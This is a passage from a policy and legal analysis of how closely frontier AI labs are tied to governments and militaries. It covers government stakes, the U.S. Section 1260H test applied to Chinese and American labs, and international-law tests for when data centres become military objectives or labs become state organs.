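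The conditions attached to a government's shares matter more than the percentage it owns. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel, the U.S. government paid nothing for a "golden share" that lets it veto certain company decisions. A golden share in a frontier lab could let officials block the sale of a model to a foreign customer or the closure of a military product line. Such a veto would be some evidence of chain-of-command authority.

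General Motors is the best example of a government gaining control over a company by funding it. In March 2009 the Obama administration made the company's chief executive resign, months before the government acquired its stake of about 60 per cent. The administration had this power because General Motors needed a rescue and nobody else would pay for one.

Donating 5 per cent of OpenAI to the government would not make the lab financially dependent on the state, because OpenAI would receive no money for the shares and would lose nothing if the government later sold them. The lab would become dependent if the government paid for new shares, as it did at Intel, and the lab spent the money on a training run it couldn't otherwise afford. Half the shares, as Sanders proposes, would at least let the government block any decision that needs a majority, if the shares carried ordinary votes. That power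 would be civilian unless a military body held the shares. One might, since the Pentagon took part in seven of the investments that the Council on Foreign Relations counted.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to all these plans. Its analyst Adam Thierer argues that full ownership, minority stakes and profit-sharing all assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He says officials would end up deciding which firms deserve help, which technical approaches to develop and which uses are acceptable. He would prefer broad taxes and general regulation. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) argues that critics of public stakes overlook the civic benefits.

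Thierer's objection seems too strong for a holding like the one in Intel, which gives officials no say over technical choices. It is more convincing on favouritism. The Commerce Department, which holds the Intel shares, also took Anthropic's models off the market in June. If it had owned 5 per cent of OpenAI and none of Anthropic at the time, it would have profited from an order that helped OpenAI's sales. Equal stakes in every lab would reduce that problem, but Altman can't make his competitors take part.

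### How early funding would give a warning

OpenAI and Google score 1 for funding dependence. Both have military income that they could give up, and it is far below a tenth of revenue in every public figure. Anthropic scores 0 to 1 because it has lost its main Pentagon contract, but the NSA uses Mythos on secret terms. SpaceX as a whole scores 1 to 2, with 1 more likely based on its latest revenue. Its AI business, counted together with X, scores 1.

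Outsiders could not have predicted the events of 2026 from these low scores. Anthropic got at most a few per cent of its revenue from the Pentagon when Hegseth threatened it, and neither the Commerce Department's order nor the NSA's reported request relied on money. Funding has been a weak indicator because the labs' commercial income is so large and the state can use its other powers without funding them.

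Federal agencies' share of a lab's revenue could also rise without its work becoming more military. If SpaceX's AI customers all cancelled with 90 days' notice, and it lost the $7.6 billion they pay each quarter, the federal share of its revenue would roughly double, from about 7 to 14 per cent, without the Pentagon buying anything more. The company would, however, be easier to pressure.

Funding dependence would be most useful as an indicator in a downturn. If investors stopped paying for ever larger training runs, a lab might turn to the government for loans, computing power or a guaranteed buyer, and the government could set conditions that a richer lab would have refused. Outsiders would probably notice this early, because Congress has to approve most large new spending and a listed company has to report its losses. The signs, falling commercial revenue and a request for public support,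 could appear months before military money made up a tenth of the lab's income.

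## Chinese AI labs and the American test for a "military company"

Congress has written a legal test for identifying civilian firms that serve an army. Section 1260H of the defence authorization act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish a yearly list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The Pentagon added Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, in June 2026. Many of the ties that can put a Chinese firm on the list resemble those OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have to the US government, so the same criteria can be used to assess these labs.

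### What makes a firm a Chinese military company

The list descends from a 1998 law aimed mainly at firms that the Chinese army owned or controlled. Congress has since widened the definition several times, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) recounts. To qualify now, a firm must operate directly or indirectly in the United States and must sell, make or export something. It must also meet one of two other conditions.

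One is a relationship with a Chinese state body named in the law. The body may own or control the firm, the firm may act on its behalf, or the two may be "affiliated". Congress added that last term in December 2024 and defined it as "in close formal or informal association". The bodies include the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the police, the Ministry of State Security, SASAC (which manages state-owned companies), MIIT (the industry ministry) and SASTIND (which coordinates weapons research).

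The other is being a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing on civilian firms and research to strengthen its armed forces. The original law, quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Hesai Tech. Co. v. U.S. Dep’t of Def* (2025), listed eight kinds of contributor, labelled A to H. A firm needs to fit only one:

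- A: it knowingly gets government help through technology programmes that military planners started.
- B: it is affiliated with MIIT, for example through research projects.
- C: it gets help, operational direction or policy guidance from SASTIND.
- D: China's cabinet defines it as a defence enterprise.
- E: it is based in a military-civil fusion zone, affiliated with one, or helped through one.
- F: it holds a military production licence.
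- G: it advertises on platforms for buying military equipment.
- H: the US secretary of defence thinks it belongs on the list.

The 2024 amendments added more criteria, including affiliation with the PLA or SASAC and selection by Beijing as a "Single Champion", a label for leading manufacturers in a narrow field.

At first, listing mainly hurt a company's reputation. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing, renewing or extending contracts with listed firms, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods or services that include those firms' products or services, except as components, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Other laws bar listed firms from some homeland security and energy funding.

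The Pentagon also cannot sign certain contracts with a company whose lobbyists work for a listed firm, as the Department of War's *Section 851 Implementation* explains. Lobbyists therefore dropped their Chinese clients. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the judge in Alibaba's lawsuit had temporarily shielded Alibaba from this rule. Americans may still use Qwen and trade Alibaba's shares.

### What evidence the courts accept

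Federal courts ruled on three of these listings within twelve days in August 2026. The rulings give the Pentagon broad discretion to decide what counts as a tie, but much less leeway for sloppy evidence or procedure.

In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit accepted fairly thin evidence against the drone maker DJI. A Chinese planning agency with links to the military had recognised DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center". A news article reported that 1,636 companies had this status, which brought subsidies and tax breaks. The Pentagon inferred that DJI was receiving such help, and the court found the inference reasonable. DJI objected that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status and were not on the Pentagon's list. The court answered that the Pentagon need not investigate every similar company before it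 lists one.

Both sides agreed that the Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industrial base. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation on that point, and the court sent the question back to the trial judge, who may read the classified version. The court did not decide whether the law requires this separate finding.

The fullest discussion of dual-use technology came in the case of Hesai, which makes lidar, the laser sensors that help cars steer themselves. The Pentagon argued that making any dual-use product was enough to meet the test. Hesai argued that a firm had to supply the Chinese government or military for defence purposes. Judge Paul Friedman rejected both readings in July 2025. He reasoned that the Pentagon's reading would have no limit, because nearly every product has some conceivable military use. He instead required a product or technology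 with "substantial military application", even if the Chinese military neither buys nor uses that company's version.

Hesai lost under this standard, although the Pentagon's lawyer conceded that the Pentagon's finding rested mainly on one article about lidar. Hesai also had, or was building, facilities in two fusion zones, which was enough for criterion E. Hesai pointed out that Amazon Web Services, Volvo and Qualcomm would qualify on the same basis. Friedman replied that a firm in a zone must still contribute to the defence industrial base, but that nothing in the text excludes subsidiaries of American companies.

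Friedman's reading is not settled law. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, reversed the judgment because the Pentagon had listed Hesai without first showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it respond. The appeal court did not discuss dual use, and it left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects the procedure.

The Pentagon did worst against WuXi AppTec, which does research and manufacturing for drug companies. A fund linked to a Chinese state-owned aviation group had put 5.32 per cent of its money into WuXi shares, but the Pentagon claimed that the group held 5.32 per cent of WuXi. The Pentagon also presented WuXi as a research partner of universities under SASTIND, when its source listed the company only as a third-party laboratory. Judge James Boasberg noted that the University of Michigan had a more direct role in one of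 the studies, so the Pentagon's logic "would make a member of the Big Ten a Chinese military company". He suspended WuXi's listing while the case continues.

### The AI firms on the list

The June list added 65 entities, 17 of them as separate companies and the rest as subsidiaries of firms already listed. Fortune noted that with the addition of Alibaba and Baidu, the United States had declared three of China's most prominent AI companies to be aiding China's military. The third is Tencent, listed since 2025. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives a brief reason for each entry.

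| Company | Stated tie to a named body | Stated reason it is a fusion contributor |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Baidu | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| SenseTime | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC | Affiliated with MIIT |
| Tencent | Indirectly affiliated with the PLA | None given |
| Huawei | Indirectly affiliated with SASAC, directly with MIIT | None given |
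| CloudWalk | Indirectly owned by and affiliated with SASAC | Named a "Little Giant", a state label for promising smaller firms |
| Yitu | Indirectly owned by SASAC; indirectly affiliated with it, MIIT, SASTIND and the PLA | None given |

Only two of these seven entries mention the armed forces. The Pentagon's published reasons for calling Alibaba a military company are the company's ties to a manager of state assets and an industry ministry. These do not show that Alibaba has ever worked for the PLA. The Pentagon may have stronger evidence that it has not published, since WuXi saw the internal report behind its own listing only after it sued.

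They are also legally vulnerable. Boasberg doubted that the law covers "indirect" affiliation, because Congress attached the words "directly or indirectly" to ownership and control, but he didn't decide the question. If other judges agree with him, Tencent's listing will have no published basis left, and Alibaba's, Baidu's and SenseTime's will depend on their ties to MIIT.

DeepSeek is not on the list, and neither are ByteDance, Moonshot AI or Zhipu, which also train leading Chinese models. Their absence doesn't rule out that they are military companies. The Pentagon removed ten firms in June only because they did not operate in the United States, and it also sends Congress a classified version of the list.

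### DeepSeek, Qwen and the Chinese armed forces

There is some evidence that the PLA uses DeepSeek's models. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related bodies, and that the company had willingly supported military and intelligence work. Reuters could not verify this. In October it reported finding a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen.

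Such records are weaker evidence of an association than they look, because DeepSeek publishes its weights, as Alibaba does for many Qwen models, and an army unit may be running them without the developer's knowledge. A tender for DeepSeek shows only that the PLA wants to use the model. Proving an association would require something like a support contract or the presence of DeepSeek engineers at a military site. Under Friedman's standard, though, it would hardly matter who installed the model, because a general-purpose model has obvious military applications either way. DeepSeek would then need only one further tie, such as a project with MIIT, to qualify as a military company.

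The accusation against Alibaba is more direct. In November 2025 the Financial Times described a White House memorandum alleging that the company helps the Chinese military with operations against American targets. The newspaper could not confirm the claim, and Alibaba denied it. In its lawsuit over the listing, Alibaba says no board member has any military affiliation and that it builds its products for retail, logistics and business computing, according to Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*.

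The Chinese state also restricts travel by AI staff. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and executives to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. A government that does this considers its researchers' knowledge a national asset, but it may be as worried about poaching or commercial secrets as about weapons.

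State influence over computing power is better documented. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and that technical problems then delayed the model. According to the Cairo Review, SASAC is pushing state-owned companies to build more computing capacity, and the current five-year plan provides for the state to buy and lease computing services and to monitor and allocate capacity nationally. Officials who allocate computing power can influence what a lab trains without owning a stake in it. Most of the known steering, however, is industrial policy carried out by civilian agencies.

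Writers draw opposite conclusions from this evidence. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, sees "no evidence" that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in the military-industrial complex, and contrasts them with American labs, whose models the Pentagon and intelligence agencies already use. He argues that Beijing can steer private labs in so many ways that it has little need to take one over, and that a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) describes "a tight integration between AI companies and the PLA" that the United States lacks.

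Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, and Pruet is a guest scientist there. They make their claim in one sentence, with one citation, while arguing for closer ties between American labs and the national security agencies, and they do not name a Chinese lab or project. A few PLA tenders don't refute Triolo's claim, which is about deep involvement, but he does not discuss them. Journalists in China also cannot sue to see military contracts the way The Intercept did, so missing evidence counts for less there.

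The public record suggests that the PLA uses Chinese models and that civilian officials steer the labs, but military direction of a lab's research is unproven. On the 0 to 3 scale, DeepSeek and Alibaba score at least 2 for control of the weights, because Chinese chatbots must register with the internet regulator, a civilian body, before they open to the public. They score 1 to 2 for chain-of-command authority under civilian bodies and 0 to 2 under military ones. The military range is wider because outsiders would probably not hear about a military order.

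### The same criteria for American labs

The same test can be applied to American labs by replacing each Chinese body with its nearest American counterpart and keeping the rest of the wording. The Pentagon stands in for the PLA. The law lets the secretary count related intelligence bodies as part of the PLA, so the NSA belongs with the Pentagon. The Commerce Department is the closest match for MIIT, and the Pentagon's technology offices are the closest match for SASTIND. SASAC has no good American equivalent.

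| Criterion | American counterpart | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close association with the armed forces or intelligence | Pentagon, NSA | Met | Met | Met, through the NSA |
| A: help through military-led technology programmes | The 2025 prototype agreements | Probably met | Probably met | Probably met until 2026 |
| B: affiliation with the industry ministry | Model testing with Commerce's CAISI | Met | Met | Met |
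| C: help, direction or guidance from the weapons research agency | Pentagon briefings and test data | Met | Met | Met until 2026 |
| D: official status as a defence enterprise | None | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| E: presence in a fusion zone | None | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| F: military production licence | Clearance for classified work | Probably met | Probably met | Met if its clearance is still valid |
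| G: advertising on military procurement platforms | Pentagon marketplaces | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| H: the secretary's own judgement | The same | His choice | His choice | His choice |

All three labs would meet the American test. OpenAI's engineers work inside the military, Google supplies the Pentagon's general AI platform, and Anthropic has had staff at the NSA. Each of these is a "close formal or informal association" in the ordinary sense of the words, and a firm with such an association doesn't also have to be a fusion contributor. Even if it did, the labs' agreements to supply classified networks would probably satisfy Friedman's requirement of substantial military application.

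Some entries are debatable. Criterion A is only probable because payment for work may not count as "assistance". Criterion F covers Chinese permits for secret weapons work, and an American facility clearance is similar but less specific to weapons.

Anthropic's result is the strangest because the Pentagon's definition of a military company would cover it even though the Pentagon has designated it a supply-chain risk. Both labels can apply because neither depends on who is in charge of the company. A handful of engineers at the NSA would be enough to meet the military company definition, while Anthropic's refusal of a contract term led to the supply-chain designation.

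Criterion B best shows how broad the test is. It expressly includes research partnerships and projects, so a lab whose only work with the government was submitting its models to CAISI, a civilian body, for safety testing would count as a contributor to the military. Comparing Commerce to MIIT is slightly unfair, because MIIT supervises SASTIND and is closer to the arms industry. But the law counts any affiliation with MIIT, whatever the project is about.

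Microsoft would also meet the test because of its Top Secret data centres, even though the Pentagon has no say over its research. Because the test puts Microsoft in the same category as Lawrence Livermore, it can't show whether a lab has become a military site.

A broad test makes more sense for the law's actual purpose. Congress wanted to keep risky suppliers out of government purchasing and warn other customers away from them, and a buyer can reasonably avoid a company over a weak tie. The same tie also arguably means more in China. Anthropic refused a Pentagon demand, sued and won in one of two courts. A Chinese lab that received a similar demand from the PLA would have much less chance of resisting, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support intelligence work. If this argument is right, a Chinese firm with few military contracts could still be more available to its army than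 OpenAI is to the Pentagon. But the Section 1260H test is based on a firm's associations, not its ability to refuse, and the American labs have at least as many associations that outsiders can document.

### How each government reads the other's labs

American officials tend to treat ties between Chinese companies and the state as military ties. *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026), from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, called the June list "a warning shot at Beijing — and Wall Street". The Chinese foreign ministry said the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to defend China's companies.

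Chinese analysts have plenty of material for the opposite case. Triolo reports that they see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the engineers at the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a private lab's values override its security demands. They can also point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board, models on classified networks, and American executives who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Amodei has argued that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals. A reader in Beijing could easily take that as national strategy, even though his company was suing the Pentagon.

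Triolo expects Beijing to interpret the withdrawal of Fable 5 the same way, whatever Commerce's reasons were. The order was civilian, but from abroad it looked like a government shutting off a company's product for national security reasons.

Each government's suspicion can help bring about what that government fears. If Washington concludes that DeepSeek already works for the PLA, it has a reason to pull American labs closer to the Pentagon, which is roughly what Generous and colleagues recommend. Chinese officials can then cite those ties when they tighten control over DeepSeek. This can happen without either government lying, as long as each counts every tie on the other side as military and treats its own as ordinary business or regulation.

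An indicator that both governments accepted could slow this down. It would have to describe a function instead of naming one country's ministries, and distinguish using a model from directing the lab that makes it. One candidate is whether a military or intelligence body can decide what a lab trains next. A wartime order to train a model for targeting would meet this indicator in either country, but buying a finished model, downloading published weights or testing for safety would not. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek clearly meets it on the public evidence.

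Verification would be the hard part. More is known about American labs' contracts, which sometimes come out through lawsuits and leaks, so a test based on public documents would make those labs look more military than Chinese ones. The two governments could start with facts narrow enough to check, such as whether a lab has staff stationed with a military or intelligence unit. Washington might refuse because it would have to answer yes for at least two labs, and Beijing would have to let someone check its answer.

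The American and Chinese governments could discuss a shared indicator in the talks on AI they have been considering since their leaders met in May 2026. Another possible venue is the international body that Chris Lehane of OpenAI has suggested, which would be modelled on the nuclear inspectorate and might include China. Triolo expects the talks to be more useful for managing crises than for controlling arms. Even in a crisis, a shared indicator would help officials who have to decide quickly whether an intrusion by a Chinese or American model was a company's mistake or a military operation.

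## How international law identifies military objects and state organs

The Pentagon's test for Chinese firms covers almost any company with military ties. International law has two narrower tests. The law of war determines when a civilian building becomes a military object that armies may attack. The law of state responsibility determines when a government is responsible for a private body's actions. The first test became urgent for the AI industry in March 2026, when Iran bombed Amazon data centres.

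### Iran's attacks on Amazon

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired drones and missiles at targets across the region. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started serious fires, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. A drone damaged a third centre, in Bahrain, soon afterwards, but it may have come down nearby, so it is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the centre. Moffet and Travers (2026) write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that the strikes are believed to be the first direct military attack on an American "hyperscaler", a company that runs cloud computing on a very large scale.

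People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food delivery apps. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon said in September it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and that its Bahrain region was still offline. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a military force parallel to the regular army, claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) found no independent confirmation. The region had already been down for months, so the outage was not evidence for or against the claim.

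Iranian state television said the Guards attacked in March to find out how the centres supported enemy military and intelligence work. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests broader motives, such as hurting America's Gulf allies and using up their air defences. It also points to Amazon's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries.

### The two-part test

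The 1949 Geneva Conventions use the term "military objective" without defining it, as *Legitimate Military Objectives* recounts. A treaty of 1977, Additional Protocol I, supplied a binding definition in Article 52(2). It sets two conditions, in the text published by the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs:

1. The object must "by their nature, location, purpose or use make an effective contribution to military action".
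2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances of the moment.

Iran, Israel and the United States never joined the protocol, but its definition binds them as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as obligatory.

A warship is a military objective by nature, and a hill overlooking a battlefield may be one by location. A commercial data centre would qualify by its present use or by its purpose, which means its intended future use. Amazon's contract with the Pentagon is therefore not enough to make its data centres military objectives. The particular building has to serve the armed forces, for example by processing intelligence or running a military AI system. A centre that only stores personnel records for park rangers employed by the US Army Corps of Engineers would not qualify, according to Just Security's analysis.

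Lawyers disagree about how closely an object's contribution must be linked to the fighting. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says the contribution need not be direct or proximate, but a study group of the International Law Association, a body of legal scholars and practitioners, requires a proximate link. Both would exclude a merely hypothetical contribution.

A data centre doesn't become a target just because soldiers use an AI model that a lab trained there before the war. The data centre itself must be in military use at the time of the attack, or the military must plan to use it. A site can also lose its military status. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* gives the example of the girls' school in Minab, Iran, that a Tomahawk missile struck on the first day of the war. The site had been a Revolutionary Guards facility many years earlier, but was undeniably civilian by the time of the strike.

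Under Article 52(3), an attacker must presume that an object that normally serves civilian purposes is civilian if its military use is in doubt. The Pentagon long denied that the law required this but reversed its position in 2023, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The presumption gives data centres significant protection in theory, because an enemy can rarely see which customers are using which servers.

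### The American view of a war effort

The United States reads the first condition more broadly than many other countries do. Its manual accepts a contribution to an enemy's "war-fighting or war-sustaining capability", even if the object doesn't contribute to a specific operation. *There may be legal basis for striking parts of Iran’s electrical grid* (2026), an essay on a Duke University blog, defends this view. It argues that power plants serving the Revolutionary Guards' businesses could be targets, and that criticism of such attacks has faded since Ukraine began bombing Russia's oil industry.

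Many states and lawyers reject the idea that earning money for a war is enough to make something a lawful target. The Expert Q&A quotes Lieutenant Colonel Casey Biggerstaff, who says that even an object that sustains a war must have a discernible causal connection to enemy military action to qualify. On that reading, a business doesn't become a target by adding to a country's general wealth.

If economic value sufficed, a frontier lab's data centre that earns billions from ordinary customers might count as a military objective even if it had no military users. Biggerstaff's version would still require evidence linking it to the armed forces. American labs have good reason to prefer this narrower version, because the law of war applies equally to both sides and Iran could adopt any reading the United States uses.

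### How lawyers assessed the strikes

There is no public evidence that any army was using the data centres Iran hit. The Pentagon requires its cloud contractors to keep data inside the United States or on Pentagon premises, unless an official authorises an exception. According to Just Security's analysis, the US military is therefore unlikely to rely on these sites for its most sensitive work. If it did use them, the analysis suggests it was more likely to run AI there than to store data, because a nearby computer responds faster. If the centres had no present or planned military use, the strikes were unlawful.

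ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) also accepts that a data centre can be a target, but finds that the public record doesn't show that this one was. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, went further and told Euronews (2026) that the site was very likely purely civilian. That is a little too confident, because a military customer would be unlikely to advertise its location during a war. But an attacker must have evidence that a site is a military objective before striking it, and Iran has published none. Iran's stated reason for the attack weakens its case, because an army can't lawfully bomb a building to find out whether it is a military objective.

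The dominant legal view is that a whole data centre can become a military objective if the armed forces use even part of it, as the lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026). According to Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations*, this is usually true even when most of the use is civilian. One military customer could therefore expose the servers that hospitals and banks rent in the same building to attack.

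The rule of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. For instance, a cyberattack that disabled only the military servers might be a feasible alternative to a bomb that would burn down the building.

Lawyers disagree about what counts as harm in a shared building. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible military objective as a single object, so they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, does count it. Both sides count civilians hurt in or near the building. A patient's death after a hospital loses its systems would also count if the loss caused the death and the attacker could foresee it. Losing access to a bank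 account doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger.

Most uses of a data centre therefore carry little weight in the legal calculation. SMEX, a digital-rights group, argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, but existing law has no such exemption. SMEX also wants operators and their customers to take precautions, which is more realistic. Governments must already protect civilians under their control from attack where feasible. They could keep military work in separate buildings, as South Korea does, or in the self-contained modular data centres that Amazon makes for the Pentagon.

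### Research offices and staff

A frontier lab's research office is harder to classify than a data centre. In 1956 the ICRC drafted a list of military objectives that included research centres for developing weapons. States never adopted the list, but an office whose staff were refining a targeting system for a war in progress could well make an effective contribution to military action. General research on language models would be too remote to qualify, even if an army might use the results later.

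The second condition protects the office better. The copies of a model on classified networks run without the lab, so destroying its headquarters would not switch them off, though it might delay the next version. The Pentagon's manual says that the military advantage from an attack need not be immediate, but it must be more than speculative. An uncertain delay to a model that the armed forces may not adopt probably does not meet that standard.

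The people inside need a separate analysis, because working in a military objective doesn't make a civilian a target. Civilians keep their protection "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of Article 51(3) of the protocol, reproduced in Crimes of War's *Art 51*. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on what direct participation means. An act must meet three conditions:

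- Threshold of harm: it is likely to harm an enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that the law protects from direct attack.
- Direct causation: it causes the harm in one causal step, or forms an integral part of a specific operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: its specific purpose is to support one side in the conflict and harm the other.

Weapons research normally fails the second condition, because someone else still has to build the weapon and decide to use it. The guidance isn't binding, and the United States doesn't accept all of it. Some experts the ICRC consulted doubted that the rule could hold in extreme cases, such as that of the nuclear weapons scientists of the Second World War. That doubt could matter for AI if governments believed that a few researchers might decide the outcome of a war. In June 2025 Israel killed at least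 nine Iranian nuclear scientists, so states may act before the legal question is settled.

Under the ICRC's conditions, an engineer who trains a model in San Francisco remains a civilian. The OpenAI engineers who install software at a military headquarters also remain civilians, although an enemy may lawfully attack the headquarters and kill them incidentally. The Anthropic engineers at the NSA are harder to classify. Teaching analysts to use Mythos is general support, which does not remove their protection from attack. But an engineer who adjusted the model during an operation to break into an enemy's air defences would probably be participating directly in hostilities, and would lose that protection while doing so.

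### The threats against technology companies

Ten days after the first strikes, Tasnim, a news agency linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of potential targets. It included Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, according to Politis' *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards List Major US Tech Firms as ‘Legitimate Targets’*. TechSpot (2026) reported that around 31 March the Guards themselves threatened 18 companies, saying that American technology and AI firms were central to designing and tracking targets. Quartz quotes the warning that "for every assassination, an American company will be destroyed". The threat apparently concerned sites in the Middle East, not in the United States.

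The list of 18 companies included Tesla, JPMorgan Chase and Abu Dhabi's AI company G42. It left out Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, although the press had reported that American forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in the war. The list seems to reflect which companies are famous or have offices in the Gulf more than which ones do military work.

Days later, a spokesman for the Guards threatened in a video the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate, the $30 billion data centre that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that the threat was conditional on the United States attacking Iranian civilian infrastructure. The video also showed a picture of Sam Altman and other chief executives, according to TechSpot (2026).

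None of this makes the companies lawful targets, because the law allows attacks only on particular objects and people, not on a company as a whole. Each Google office or Nvidia warehouse would have to meet the two-part test by itself. To attack Stargate lawfully, Iran would need evidence that an enemy's armed forces were using the site or planned to use it, and OpenAI's work for the Pentagon elsewhere is not such evidence.

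Iran's wording sounds more like a threat of reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop breaking the law. Customary law still permits some reprisals, but only as a last resort, in proportion to the enemy's violation, and never for revenge. Promising to destroy a company for every assassination hardly fits those limits. TechRepublic's *Iran Threatens to Attack Apple, Google, and Other US Tech Firms* reported that the Guards also told employees to leave their workplaces and residents to move at least a kilometre away. Such a warning may save lives, but it does not make a civilian office a military objective.

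### When a private body counts as the state

The law of state responsibility sometimes treats a private group's acts as the government's. Otherwise, a government could escape its obligations by having the group do what its own army may not. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, set out the tests in *Nicaragua v. United States* in 1986.

In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua wanted the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for everything the contras did. The court considered two possible grounds for doing so.

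The first was complete dependence. A group counts as a state organ, whatever its legal status, if it depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument. The state is then responsible for all the group's official acts. The contras had relied heavily on American money, but the court was not persuaded that the United States controlled them in every field. They also kept fighting after Congress cut off military aid.

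The second was effective control, under which a state is responsible for a particular operation if it directed or controlled it, even if the group that carried it out is otherwise independent. The court held that financing and training the contras, and even helping to select their targets, did not prove that the United States controlled the operations in which they committed abuses. It did hold the United States responsible for mining Nicaragua's harbours, because the people who laid the mines were paid by American agents and acted on their instructions.

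The court applied both tests again in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. Serbia had supplied the Bosnian Serb army and paid the salaries of some of its officers, including its commander, Ratko Mladić. The court still found no complete dependence, partly because the Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Serbia over strategy, which showed that they had some real independence. It also found no proof that Serbia had directed the massacre at Srebrenica. It held Serbia responsible for failing to prevent the genocide and punish those who committed it, but not for the killings.

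The court rejected a looser test that the UN's Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal had used in 1999. Under that test, a state was responsible for the acts of an organised armed group if it had "overall control" of the group, even without proof that it had given instructions for each operation. The court thought this stretched a state's responsibility too far beyond its own conduct.

Few companies will count as completely dependent on a state if an army on a foreign government's payroll does not. A frontier lab has private investors, many customers and managers who can refuse government demands. Anthropic's refusal of Hegseth's demand is better evidence of independence than the disagreements that helped persuade the court in the Bosnian case. Public ownership alone wouldn't make a lab completely dependent, because international law normally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state.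 The company that runs Livermore comes closer to complete dependence, since it exists to operate a government laboratory under a government contract. Even then, a court might prefer to ask whether the company exercises governmental authority, which is another ground for holding a state responsible.

Effective control is much more plausible for a frontier lab. If NSA officials directed an Anthropic engineer through a particular hacking operation, the United States would probably be responsible for it, as it was for the mines. Anthropic's other work would remain private. No test of control is needed if NSA staff carry out the operation themselves, because the NSA is part of the state.

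### Where the tests diverge

A single military customer can make a data centre a lawful target, even if the company that owns it is fully independent and unaware of the military use. If a Chinese army unit ran DeepSeek's open weights in a rented building, that building might qualify as a military objective. This would not make DeepSeek's offices a military objective or the company an organ of the Chinese state.

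An institution can be a state organ without being a military objective. A government cancer institute is part of the state, but an army may not bomb it unless it contributes to military action. The law of state responsibility doesn't distinguish between military and civilian agencies, so an order from the Commerce Department counts as much as one from the NSA.

The five indicators therefore provide evidence for different tests.

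| Indicator | Military objective | Complete dependence | Effective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the weights | Only for the machines on which the military runs its copy | Some, if the state decides everything about the leading models | Some, for a release or change that officials ordered |
| Classified work | The strongest evidence, but only for the site where the work happens | Weak, because an independent contractor can keep secrets | Weak without proof of who directed the work |
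| Chain-of-command authority | Not needed | Essential, and must leave no real autonomy | Essential, for the act in question |
| Funding dependence | Not evidence of use | Important, but not enough alone | Not enough, even if the money pays for the operation |
| Publication restrictions | Almost none | Weak | Only for the papers that officials withheld |

A de facto military site differs somewhat from both a lawful target and a state organ. A single rented server room can meet the target test. The complete dependence test is too strict, because a lab could let the Pentagon choose all its research projects and still run an independent consumer business. Effective control is the most useful model, since it requires evidence about who made a particular decision. An outsider could apply it to the decisions behind each major training run and release. If military officials had made most of them,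 the lab would be a military site well before a court called it a state organ.

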